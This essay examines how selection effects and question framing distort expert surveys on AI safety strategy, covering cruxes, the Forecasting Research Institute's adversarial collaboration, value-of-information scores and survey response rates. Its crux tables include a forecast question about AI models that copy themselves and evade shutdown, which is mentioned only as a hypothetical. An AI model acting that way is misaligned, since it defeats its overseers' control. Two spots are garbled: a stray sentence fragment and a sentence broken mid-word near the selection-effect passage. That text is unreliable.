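# Selection effects and framing bias in asking experts about AI safety strategy

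## Strategic cruxes and the ways experts are asked about them

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety is the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through accidents, misuse or loss of human control. Much of it concerns systems that nobody has built yet, so governments, companies and charitable funders have little past experience to go on when choosing policies, and many ask experts instead. Elicitation is the general name for any procedure that draws out people's judgments, from a questionnaire sent to thousands of researchers to a moderated workshop for a dozen.

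Experts on AI disagree a great deal, and some of the disagreement comes from how they are surveyed. Survey results can be biased because the people who reply differ from those who don't (a selection effect) or because of how a question is worded (a framing effect). Either bias does the most damage when a decision depends on a single disputed question.

### Cruxes

A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's conclusion about another question. The idea comes from "double crux", a conversation method that the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) developed for its reasoning workshops. In CFAR's example, two people disagree about a claim A, that middle-school students should wear uniforms. They look for a second claim B that they also disagree about, where the believer would give up A if they learned that B was false, and the sceptic would accept A if they learned that B was true.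 B might be that uniforms reduce class distinctions because rich and poor students can no longer judge each other by their clothes.

The believer holds "if not B, then not A" and the sceptic holds "if B, then A", so they agree that A is true if and only if B is, even though they still disagree about both. This is progress if B is easier to investigate than A. If it isn't, they look for a claim C that B depends on, and continue until they reach something they can research or test.

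In this procedure, the two people find a disagreement, use specific test cases to clarify its terms, and write down their own cruxes separately so that neither anchors on the other's thinking. They then compare lists. If they share a crux, each imagines it settled the other way and checks whether they would change their mind.

Sometimes no single crux exists. CFAR gives the example of a person with about eight reasons for a belief, any five of which would be enough. That person could lose any three and still hold the belief, so no one reason is a crux. A reader commenting on *Double Crux*, the copy of CFAR's account on the forum LessWrong, suspected that when the method works, the crux itself contributes little and people mainly benefit from having something to do other than try to win. CFAR's account can't rule this out because it rests on CFAR's own workshop experience and includes no controlled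 comparison.

A strategic crux is a crux for a decision about AI safety strategy, such as whether to slow development. In a double crux conversation, people report what would change their own minds, whereas a published list of strategic cruxes is usually an author's claim about what would, or should, change other people's minds.

### Three questions and the decisions they flip

Timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of capability, and the stated level matters as much as the date. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (November 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive during 2027, absent a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean roughly that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

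Whether to impose strict safety requirements on AI developers now depends on timelines. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organization RAND, say that aggressive near-term requirements are based on short timelines, while a wait-and-see approach to workforce policy is based on longer ones. They also cite wargames from 2024 in which participants' recommendations varied dramatically with the lead time they thought they had, and also varied with how they defined artificial general intelligence (AGI). The RAND report defines AGI as, roughly, AI that performs most economically valuable work at or above human level. The wargames are therefore decent evidence that timelines and definitions together affect advice, but weaker evidence about the effect of timelines alone.

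The offense-defense balance compares the resources an attacker needs to succeed with those a defender needs to stop the attack. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to release a model to the public that is very good at finding security holes in software. Wide release protects people if the model makes holes easier to patch than to exploit. If exploiting them becomes easier than patching them, the developer should hold the model back, or at least give defenders a head start. A high score on a hacking benchmark isn't enough to decide this, because the balance also depends on practical barriers to exploitation, as Sarma and colleagues point out.

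Control cost is the money, delay or forgone capability required to keep AI systems under reliable human control. It affects whether governments need to arrange a joint slowdown or can leave each company to look after its own safety. A company can absorb a few weeks of extra testing, but if control takes a year, a company that accepts that delay alone may fall behind a less careful rival. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies describe intense competitive pressure against slowing down unilaterally and ask for US support for an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate pace.

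Each of these is a crux only for some people. Someone who opposes all AI regulation on principle will not change their vote when the forecast moves from 2045 to 2028, even if they enjoy debating the forecast.

### RAND's list is a different one

There is no agreed list of cruxes. Sarma and colleagues give three:

- Capability: will more computing power and data, applied to existing methods, be enough to reach AGI, or does it take fundamentally new approaches?
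- Diffusion: once AGI-level capabilities exist, how quickly will they transform the economy and society?
- Takeoff: once AI matches humans on key cognitive tasks, how quickly will it improve further, and will anyone see this in time to respond?

The RAND report's list of cruxes includes neither the offense-defense balance nor control cost, though the balance appears elsewhere in the report as something that should inform when security policies tighten. Timelines are missing because the report defines a crux as an empirical question whose different answers produce different timeline estimates. A legislator would instead use the timeline as a premise in deciding how to vote. An answer to one of the report's cruxes can therefore affect that decision through the timeline. If scaling existing methods is enough, AGI comes soon, and if AGI comes soon, safety rules are urgent.

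I-should-be-earlier-or-later questions fit RAND's definition unevenly, though.

Diffusion begins only after AGI-level capabilities exist, so it affects the date of economic transformation but not the date those capabilities arrive. The report treats the two dates as separate things to forecast.

Another RAND paper, *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026), divides the same debate in yet another way. It starts from two prerequisites for benefiting from AI: an ecosystem in which humans keep meaningful agency alongside AI, and a global security architecture stable enough to let people build that ecosystem. An expert who ranks the items on any one of these lists has already accepted that list's framing of the debate.

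### Four ways of asking

A mass survey sends one questionnaire to everyone on a long list and counts the answers. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the best-known example, a survey sent in several rounds since 2016 to people who publish at leading AI venues.

An interview study covers fewer people in order to learn the reasons behind their views. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers. Of these, 25 agreed, and each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes.

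A recurring forecasting panel surveys the same recruited experts over time, so a shift in the answers is more likely to mean that people changed their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute runs one called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP).

In a structured debate, opposing camps exchange arguments and forecasts. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together subject experts and superforecasters (generalists with highly accurate records in forecasting tournaments). Sarma and colleagues note that the two groups still disagreed substantially about AI risk after months of deliberation.

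### Medians, selection and framing

Reports of expert surveys usually lead with the median, the middle answer when all the answers are ranked from lowest to highest. A few extreme answers can change the mean a lot but barely affect the median. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked researchers in 2023 for the probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. For one version of the question, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, because most answers were low and a minority were very high.

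Group forecasts of dates often involve two medians. Each forecaster's own median is the year by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened, and the group's is the median of those years. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* uses this method and reports a group median of 2030 for AI that beats humans at every cognitive task. The respondents had chosen to take part in an online forecasting exercise.

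A selection effect is a distortion that arises because the people who answer differ from the people they are taken to represent. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, provide a good illustration. They polled the audience at a Harvard talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk, 93% of the 89 people in their matched sample agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In earlier polls with the same wording, 70% of US voters agreed in 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Opinion may have moved between the polls, but I doubt

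ful readers can set the dates aside and still see the trouble: anyone who reported the 93% as the view of "Harvard" would be describing the people who came out on a weekday evening for that particular book.

The same problem affects interviews. In the study by Field and colleagues, 20 of the 25 participants (80%) named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. The team had found some participants by searching for papers with phrases such as "intelligence explosion", and ten more through referrals and professional contacts. They asked for referrals to people who might disagree, but most of the researchers they interviewed had already thought about the subject, so the result is weak evidence of what the wider field believes.

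A gap between two groups can have causes other than selection. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 39% of US adults and 91% of staff at the AI company Anthropic expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Staff may know more about what is coming, or people who already expected rapid progress may have been more likely to apply for jobs there. The finding is distorted when someone presents the 91% as what experts in general believe.

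A framing effect is a change in answers caused by the wording, format or context of a question when its subject stays the same. Grace and colleagues obtained a median of 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor. Sarma and colleagues cite this 69-year gap as a framing effect, but they also write in their summary that the later milestone requires economic deployment as well as capability. If so, the two questions are about different things, and part of the gap reflects that difference rather than framing.

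### One field, opposite headlines

Suppose a field has 100 researchers, and a pollster asks them whether the government should ban companies from training larger AI models next year. If everyone replied, 40 would say yes and 60 would say no. But the people who want a ban feel more strongly, so 30 of those 40 reply, while only 20 of the other 60 do. The pollster counts 30 yeses among 50 replies and reports that 60% of AI researchers want a ban.

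In general, if a share $p$ of the field would say yes, and the yes and no camps reply at rates $r_1$ and $r_2$, the share of yeses among the replies is

$$\frac{p\,r_1}{p\,r_1 + (1-p)\,r_2}.$$

Here that is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2), or 60%. A false majority appears when $r_1/r_2$ exceeds $(1-p)/p$, which in this field is 1.5. The overall response rate of 50% would look excellent for a survey of busy people, and readers could not detect the problem from it.

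Now suppose all 100 reply, but the pollster changes one word and asks whether the government should *allow* companies to train larger models next year. Refusing to allow something amounts to forbidding it, so the 60 who opposed a ban should say yes. If 15 of them hear "allow" as an endorsement and say no, the count is 45 yes and 55 no, and the headline is that most AI researchers would not allow larger models. Under the original wording, the headline from the same 100 people would be that most AI researchers oppose a ban.

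A bigger survey fixes neither problem. With 10,000 researchers and the same reply rates, the first poll would still show 60% support for a ban. Following up with the people who didn't reply would correct that figure, but it wouldn't change how the word "allow" affects answers.

The same questions apply to real headlines. In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of those questioned in a new survey favour slowing or stopping frontier AI development. The headline replaces "those questioned" with "AI researchers", and "slowing or stopping" groups a researcher who wants a three-month delay with one who wants a permanent halt.

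Errors can also arise after the answers are collected. The LEAP panel asked experts to predict what share of their fellow panelists would say, in 2030, that AI had most closely followed a "rapid" scenario, and the average prediction was 23%. The institute's report at first presented this figure as a probability. According to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, the post that presented the panel, the institute corrected the wording after criticism. The difference is large, because an expert who was sure that 23% of the panelists would choose the rapid scenario would answer 23% while thinking it almost impossible that most of them would choose it.

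## How to tell whether a question is a crux and how much it matters

People who study AI argue a lot about whether it will speed up economic growth. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a 2024 report from the Forecasting Research Institute, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked 22 people how they would judge the danger from AI if US growth averaged at least 4% a year between 2023 and 2030. Half of them saw a serious chance that AI would destroy humanity this century, and half thought it very unlikely. The median person in each half would not have changed their forecast at all, so growth at that rate wasn't a crux for them, though it may be well worth arguing about.

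Conditional forecasts, which are probabilities given on the assumption that some other event happens, make it possible to check this with numbers. Call the outcome people ultimately care about $U$ and the candidate crux $C$. A person's forecasts are consistent only if

$$P(U) = P(C)\,P(U \mid C) + (1 - P(C))\,P(U \mid \text{not } C).$$

If the two conditional forecasts are equal, $C$ is not a crux for that person. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated $P(U \mid \text{not } C)$ from this equation after asking for the other three quantities.

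Rosenberg and colleagues rank cruxes by the shift a person should expect on average, not just by the size of the shift if the event happens, because some events would change minds dramatically but will almost certainly not happen. They call such events "red flags". The median skeptic in their study would have gone from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030, but gave that about a 0.25% chance.

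### The adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, opponents agree in advance on what evidence would bring their views closer together. The Institute ran this one in April and May 2023, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published a version of the report in 2025.

The 11 "skeptics" came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where they had put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 below 1%. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The organizers picked people who had explained their forecasts well and worked well with others. For the 11 "concerned" participants, they sought people likely to put that chance above 10%. They started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the project's charitable funder, and then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. This design leaves out most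 people with views in between, who might have been the easiest to persuade.

The question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below one million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

Over eight weeks, the median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant put in 31. They debated on a private forum, and every two weeks each person had a video call with someone from the other camp to summarize each other's views and look for cruxes. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas. The staff turned 33 of them into questions for forecasts of about ten minutes, and chose four questions for forecasts of about an hour.

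The median skeptic started at 0.10% and finished at 0.12%, while the median concerned participant went from 25% to 20%. Even these changes overstate the effect of the discussion. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because of how governments and the public were responding to AI after the release of GPT-4.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the stalemate. At the end, each camp listed the other's best arguments, and the lists mostly matched what the other camp had written for itself. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed that the skeptics' list left out one of the concerned participants' arguments, that humanity survives only if many things go right.

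### A score for one person

The value of information (VOI) is how much a person expects the answer to $C$ to change their forecast of $U$. It averages the two possible shifts, weighting each by how likely the person thinks that answer is. Rosenberg and colleagues measure the shifts on a logarithmic scale, because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. In symbols,

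$$\text{VOI} = P(C)\,D\big(P(U \mid C),\,P(U)\big) + (1-P(C))\,D\big(P(U \mid \text{not } C),\,P(U)\big),$$

where $D(x,y) = x\log_{10}\frac{x}{y} + (1-x)\log_{10}\frac{1-x}{1-y}$ measures how far a forecast has moved from $y$ to $x$.

In the report's example, Alice gives a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 35% chance that AI will show it can copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. She would raise her estimate of catastrophe to 28% if AI does show this, and lower it to 15.7% if it doesn't. The VOI of this question is 0.0045, which is hard to interpret by itself, so Rosenberg and colleagues divide it by the VOI of a question whose answer would settle whether the catastrophe happens. Alice's crux scores 2.08% of that maximum, which was relatively good for the study.

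The division also makes the camps comparable. Someone at 0.1% is already nearly certain, so even a perfect question would have a VOI of only 0.0034, compared with 0.24 for someone at 25%.

### A score for two camps

The value of discrimination (VOD) is how much less two people should expect to disagree once they know the answer to $C$. When it is positive the question is a "convergent" crux, and when it is negative a "divergent" one. Here is an invented example:

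| | Camp A | Camp B | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that the answer is "yes" | 50% | 20% | |
| Catastrophe if "yes" | 40% | 3% | 37 points |
| Catastrophe if "no" | 10% | 0.25% | 9.75 points |
| Catastrophe, current forecast | 25% | 0.8% | 24.2 points |

A "yes" makes both camps more worried and widens the gap from 24.2 to 37 points. A "no" shrinks it to 9.75. The expected gap depends on how likely a "yes" is, which the camps disagree about. Splitting the difference at 35% gives

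$$0.35 \times 37 + 0.65 \times 9.75 \approx 19.3 \text{ points},$$

about a fifth less than today.

Nearly all of that reduction comes from camp A. Its forecasts average 25% only if "yes" has a 50% chance. If "yes" has a 35% chance, they average 20.5%, while camp B's average rises from 0.8% to 1.2%. If both camps had given "yes" the same probability, and camp A remained the more worried one whatever the answer, the expected gap would have stayed at its current size, because people with consistent forecasts don't expect their own forecast to change on average. A good convergent crux is therefore an event whose probability the camps disagree about and whose outcome would clearly change at least one camp's forecast.

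Rosenberg and colleagues do the calculation slightly differently. They combine the camps' odds with a geometric mean, so odds of 1:1 and 1:4 become 1:2, or 33%. They also measure disagreement by what each person would gain in forecasting score by adopting the other's forecast if the other is right. For forecasts $a$ and $b$, this is proportional to

$$(a-b)\left(\ln\frac{a}{1-a} - \ln\frac{b}{1-b}\right).$$

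On that scale, the invented crux removes about 31% of the disagreement. The result depends on the scale, so a claim that a question "explains a fifth of the disagreement" needs to include the scale used.

### What the best cruxes explained

The strongest convergent crux was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade being switched off. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. This question, in its quick or its longer version, had the largest expected reduction in disagreement for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant. No other question ranked first for more than seven pairs.

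The figures below are medians from Rosenberg and colleagues. A negative number in the last column means the pair should expect to disagree more.

| Event by 2030 | Chance, skeptics | Chance, concerned | VOI as share of maximum, skeptics | VOI as share of maximum, concerned | Share of disagreement removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR finds models can replicate and evade shutdown | 1% | 25% | 0.90% | 1.35% | 5.35% |
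| Computing power needed for top performance in a major AI field falls 100-fold within a month | 2% | 15% | 0.00% | 0.06% | 1.43% |
| Median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 5% | 30% | 1.15% | 0.43% | 0.57% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 3% | 20% | 0.00% | 2.43% | −10.33% |
| US government requires testing before AI systems are deployed | 10% | 80% | 0.00% | 0.00% | −0.03% |

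The last row is the clearest case of a disagreement that isn't a crux. The camps were 70 points apart on whether the government would require testing, but learning the answer would not have changed the median person's estimate of the risk in either camp.

Even the METR crux is expected to close only about a twentieth of the gap. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with the pair in the middle of the ranking, whom they call Blake and Yael. Blake put the probability of catastrophe at 0.2% and would hardly change it either way. Yael put it at 22.9% and would go up to 30.5% if METR found the abilities and down to 19.4% if it didn't. Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%, which combine to about 22%. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the 22.7-point gap should shrink by 1.22 points, or 5.35%. They seem to have taken the percentage from the logarithmic scale and applied it to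 the gap in points. Averaging the two possible gaps directly gives a reduction of about one point, or 4.6%.

Most of this convergence would come from METR reporting no such abilities by 2030, in which case the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to about 23%. A positive finding would move the skeptics much further in relative terms, from 0.1% to 1%, but they didn't expect one.

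Each person's own best question had a higher value of information (VOI) than the group's best question. It reached 5.3% of the maximum VOI for the median concerned participant and 9.5% for the median skeptic. But the best question varied from person to person, and many of the rankings are too close to separate with 22 participants.

A longer-term question about growth shows another way a popular topic can fail as a crux. The concerned camp gave a median 43% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, the skeptics gave 2%, and the two camps' ranges didn't overlap. The question was the most informative one for the concerned camp. But across both camps, ten people said such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely, and four said it would make no difference. Some took such growth as a sign that people can control powerful AI, and others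 as a sign that dangerous AI is coming. Based on the median pair's forecasts, answering the question would widen the disagreement.

### Did the participants choose cruxes that suited them?

Participants suggested many of the questions and then rated them, so each camp may have favoured cruxes that were unlikely to embarrass it. The results give some reason to suspect this. Each camp's best question resolving by 2030 was whether people like its own members would change their minds. Another high-ranking question for the concerned camp was whether experts it chose would judge that someone had found a theoretical solution to alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend). The median skeptic would not have changed their view at all in response.

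The skeptics' top cruxes were all events they considered unlikely, but this is weak evidence of bias, because a completely open-minded skeptic would show the same pattern. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% cannot consistently give more than a 10% chance to an event that would raise it to 1%. Rosenberg and colleagues also favour an innocent explanation for trusting one's peers, which is that if people whose reasoning I respect have changed their minds by 2030, they have probably seen something I would find convincing too.

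More troubling, the ratings don't seem to predict what people do. Concerned participants often said that particular AI policies would barely change their forecasts, but three of them lowered their forecasts during the project because policymakers were paying attention to AI. Answers also depended on how long people thought. In the quick version of the question about AI killing growing numbers of people, the median concerned participant said such events would raise their forecast to 37%. In the hour-long version, the median was 17%, below where the camp had started, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. I would trust the broad finding that no single question moved people much, but not the exact order of the list.

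The Institute attributes the small shifts to the camps' different worldviews. Skeptics expected the world to change slowly and distrusted long theoretical arguments. Concerned participants gave such arguments more weight and started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to others. This explanation fits what participants said, but small shifts alone can't establish it, because they would also appear if 2030 is too early to learn much about 2100 or if the project missed the best questions. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities.

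One reader of the Forum summary argued that trust in long arguments counts as a worldview only if the concerned camp shows it on other subjects, and might otherwise be special pleading for a favourite idea. Another replied that anyone predicting a break with history has to offer a theory, whatever kind of argument they usually prefer. A third thought the incentives were lopsided, since AI safety researchers are among the most important people alive if they are right, while a superforecaster loses little by raising a forecast from 0.1% to 2%.

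Repeating the exercise with the same people on a topic other than AI would help settle this, and the Institute lists it as future work. Until someone does this, "worldview" is mostly a label for the disagreement that the cruxes did not explain.

### Conditional trees

The collaboration asked about one crux at a time. Nobody forecast what they would think if both METR found dangerous abilities and governments responded strongly, so the results can't show how cruxes combine. The Institute's Conditional Trees project addresses this. Rosenberg and colleagues describe it as using AI experts' forecasts to build a tree of conditional probabilities that is as informative as possible about AI risk.

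A tree starts with one crux and splits into a "yes" branch and a "no" branch. Each branch then gets its own next question, chosen to be informative in that future. In the invented example, camp A puts catastrophe at 40% after a "yes". The next question on that branch might be whether governments agree on and enforce strict limits. Camp A gives this a 25% chance, and puts catastrophe at 10% with the limits and 50% without them, for a weighted average of 40%. After a "no", the same question might make no difference, so that branch would need a different one.

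Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives its contribution to the total risk. For camp A, the path with a "yes" and no limits has a probability of 0.5 × 0.75 = 37.5%, and half of those futures end in catastrophe. That path therefore contributes 18.75 of camp A's 25 percentage points of risk, or three-quarters. Camp B's risk might lie on other paths, and a list of separate cruxes would not show this.

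The drawback is that the number of questions in a tree grows quickly. Five levels of yes-or-no questions need up to 31 questions, and by the last level people are giving probabilities that assume four other events. There is little evidence on whether anyone is well calibrated on forecasts with even one assumption.

### The pace of AI and what follows from it

Timelines would be a natural first question in this tree. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives conditional forecasts collected between 19 May and 10 June 2026 from LEAP, the Institute's recurring expert panel. The panel considered two scenarios for 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. A catastrophe meant AI directly causing the deaths of more than 10% of the world's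 population within five years.

After slow progress, the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. After rapid progress, the figures were 1%, 5% and 10%. The share of all catastrophic risk this century that experts attributed to AI also rose, from roughly 30% to 67%. Both optimists and pessimists said in written comments that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective measures before one killed 10% of humanity.

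These figures are not comparable with the collaboration's, because the collaboration defined catastrophe far more strictly. They also don't mean that a government could cut the risk from 10% to 2% by slowing AI down, because a conditional forecast includes everything the condition suggests about the world. A future in which AI progress was slow because the technology proved difficult may differ a lot from one in which governments held it back.

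A fivefold increase makes the pace of progress look like a strong crux, but it doesn't show whether disagreement about pace is why experts disagree about outcomes. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) tested this for the US economy in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper also issued by the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER). They asked economists and other groups how likely slow, moderate and rapid AI progress were by 2030, and what economic growth would be in each case. Respondents also gave a range for the rapid scenario and for their overall forecast.

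The method, a variance decomposition, divides the total spread in these forecasts among its sources. Imagine drawing a scenario at random, then an economist, and then a growth rate from the range that this economist considers plausible in that scenario. The results vary from draw to draw for four reasons, and their shares add up to 100%. For growth to 2030 the shares were:

| Source of spread | Share |
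| --- | --- |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% |

Most of the spread reflects uncertainty rather than disagreement. The disagreement is almost entirely about what AI would do to the economy, with very little about how fast AI will advance. The same pattern held for other economic outcomes and for the AI experts. This contradicts the economist Cunningham, whom Karger and colleagues quote as writing in 2025 that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics".

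The method doesn't always produce this result. Suppose one forecaster gives rapid progress a 40% chance and another gives it 10%. The first expects growth of 8% with rapid progress and 2% without it, while the second expects 6% and 2.4%. With modest uncertainty in each scenario, disagreement about pace makes up 11% of the spread and disagreement about effects only 3%.

The share attributed to pace depends on how much difference people think pace makes. The median economist expected growth of 3.3% with rapid AI progress, 2.6% with moderate progress and 2.0% with slow progress. Because these differences are small, even strong disagreement about pace can't have much effect on growth forecasts. Someone who expects rapid AI progress to bring 30% growth would get a very different breakdown.

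The scenarios are also crude. Two people who both imagine "rapid" progress may picture different AI systems, and their disagreement about AI then counts as disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this but think the effect is small, judging by the explanations people wrote. They also merged the slow and moderate scenarios for the calculation, which hides any disagreement about which is more likely. I estimate from the published quartiles that merging them shifts less than two percentage points from one kind of disagreement to the other, too little to change the conclusion.

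Nobody has published the same breakdown for catastrophe forecasts, but the panel's figures allow a rough guess. A quarter of the economists gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. Two people at those points who both accepted the panel's 2% and 10% would differ by only about one percentage point in their overall forecasts of catastrophe. The camps in the collaboration were about 20 points apart, on a much stricter definition of catastrophe. They nearly agreed on the chance that AI would outperform humans in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, which the skeptics put at 90% and the concerned camp at 88%. They disagreed about what would come next. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median skeptic expected this in 2450.

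## Who is asked and who answers

Selection affects who answers a survey of AI experts at three stages. People first choose the work that qualifies them as experts, organizers then decide whom to invite, and only some of those invited reply. Survey reports usually describe the invitation list and give the response rate, but they seldom cover why people entered the field. On questions about AI risk, those reasons may distort the answers more than anything the organizers do.

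### The lists

The sampling frame is the list from which organizers draw the people they invite. Nobody keeps a register of AI experts, so organizers have to build a list for each study.

For the AI Impacts survey of October 2023, Grace and colleagues wrote to every author they could reach who had published in the previous year at six leading venues (five conferences and a journal), about 20,000 people in all. The 2022 round had covered only two of these. Authors from the four new venues held similar opinions to those from the original two, so the choice among leading venues probably matters little. But the list leaves out engineers at AI companies who never publish, and most people who study security or AI policy. Grace and colleagues also caution that the people on the list are experts in AI research, not in forecasting.

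The 2024 University College London (UCL) survey, reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), used a much wider list. The team collected 43,325 AI papers posted on the preprint site arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024. These had 165,226 authors, and the team emailed a random sample of 99,516. The list includes scientists from other fields who use AI tools and social scientists who study AI. The team chose arXiv partly because company researchers use it, but 77% of the final sample worked at universities or research organizations. The questionnaire was available only in English, and just 8% of those who named a country worked in China.

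Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people. Most were authors at the NeurIPS conference, about 100 were PhD students in machine learning, and about 20 were Field's LinkedIn connections. Field also wrote to AI safety researchers from ERA:AI, a Cambridge fellowship, who make up most of the safety researchers in the sample. Every average Field reports for the safety researchers is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that there were only seven of them.

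The LEAP forecasting panel has fewer members, chosen for their standing or their record. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes them as top AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and high-performing forecasters, whose views the Institute tracks every month. This mix doesn't match any natural population, so the panel's median depends on how many members come from each group. Suppose industry staff all put some risk at 20% and economists all put it at 5%. A panel of 60 industry staff and 40 economists would have a median of 20%, while a panel of 40 industry staff and 60 economists would have a median of 5%. This makes each group's results easier to interpret than the whole panel's. A monthly panel also loses members over time, and those who stay are presumably the ones who like forecasting.

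The choice of respondents is most disputed when the list is small. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* covered people at an event about existential risk. One commenter objected that the respondents came mostly from one social cluster, which didn't include people around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) or the campaign group PauseAI. Both groups are known for being unusually worried, so leaving them out would tend to make "AI safety leaders" look less worried than they are. A person who ran the survey replied that the respondents still held a wide range of views. That may be true, but it doesn't tell us what the people left out would have answered.

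### Response rates

| Study | People on the list | Invited | Answered | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 survey | Authors at six leading AI venues | about 20,000 | 2,778 | 15% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024 survey | Authors of AI papers on a preprint site | 99,516 | 4,260 | 4.3% |
| Field, 2025 survey | Mostly NeurIPS authors, plus students, contacts and safety fellows | 1,090 | 111 | 10% |
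| Field and colleagues, 2025 interviews | Authors, workshop participants and referrals | 182 | 25 | 14% |

The UCL team reports a response rate of 7.6%, which counts all 7,595 people who started the survey. Of these, 5,318 finished, and the team analyzed the 4,260 who had also ticked the consent box. Counting only those 4,260 gives a rate of 4.3%, which is the figure to compare with the other studies.

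People who quit a survey partway through may be reacting to its questions, unlike those who delete the invitation unread. In the UCL survey, 30% of those who started didn't finish. In the AI Impacts survey, 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the last page, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defence of its methods by the survey's leader, Katja Grace. The two teams may define a start differently, since a person can open a survey without answering anything.

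Money probably explains part of the gap in response rates. AI Impacts paid respondents about $50 each, announced the survey in advance and sent many reminders. The UCL team paid nothing and sent two reminders. Grace also cites a 2003 analysis of 199 surveys. The median response rate was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was closer to 10%, so 15% is respectable by that standard.

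### How non-response shifts an average

A low response rate doesn't by itself make a survey wrong. Let $r$ be a person's chance of replying and $y$ their opinion, expressed as a number, and let a bar mean the average over everyone invited. In a large survey the average opinion among those who reply is close to $\overline{ry}/\bar r$, because each person counts in proportion to their chance of replying. Subtracting the true average $\bar y$ gives the bias:

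$$\text{bias} = \frac{\overline{ry}}{\bar r} - \bar y = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(r, y)}{\bar r}.$$

The covariance in the numerator is positive if people with higher values of $y$ are more likely to reply. If $y$ and replying are unrelated, the covariance is zero, and even a survey that only 4% of people answer has no bias. But a low response rate leaves room for more bias. If all of a group's members reply, the group is overrepresented by a factor of about 6.7 when the overall response rate is 15%, and by about 23 when it is 4.3%, and these are the largest factors possible at those rates.

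Here is an example with a list of AI researchers, some of whom worry a great deal about catastrophe:

| | Concerned | Everyone else |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of those invited | 3% | 97% |
| Chance of replying | 51.5% | 13.9% |
| Share of those who reply | 10.3% | 89.7% |
| Average estimate of the risk | 30% | 5% |

The true average is 0.03 × 30% + 0.97 × 5% = 5.75%. Among those who reply, it is 0.103 × 30% + 0.897 × 5%, or about 7.6%, a bias of 1.8 points. The formula gives the same bias when the covariance, about 0.27 percentage points, is divided by the overall response rate of 0.15.

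The risk estimates are invented, but the shares are loosely based on survey results. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 10.3% of respondents said the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had been "a particular interest" of theirs. Grace treats this as a rough upper limit on the share of respondents in the AI safety community. The 3% is the share of UCL respondents who named existential risk when asked what worried them most about AI. This is only a rough proxy, because a person can worry more about misinformation and still think extinction fairly likely.

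Even if concerned researchers were almost four times as likely to reply, the average would rise by less than two points. The median would move even less. If every concerned researcher answers above the median, the median reply falls at about the 56th percentile of everyone else's answers, when it should fall at about the 52nd. The answers at those two percentiles could easily be the same in a survey where many people give the same round number.

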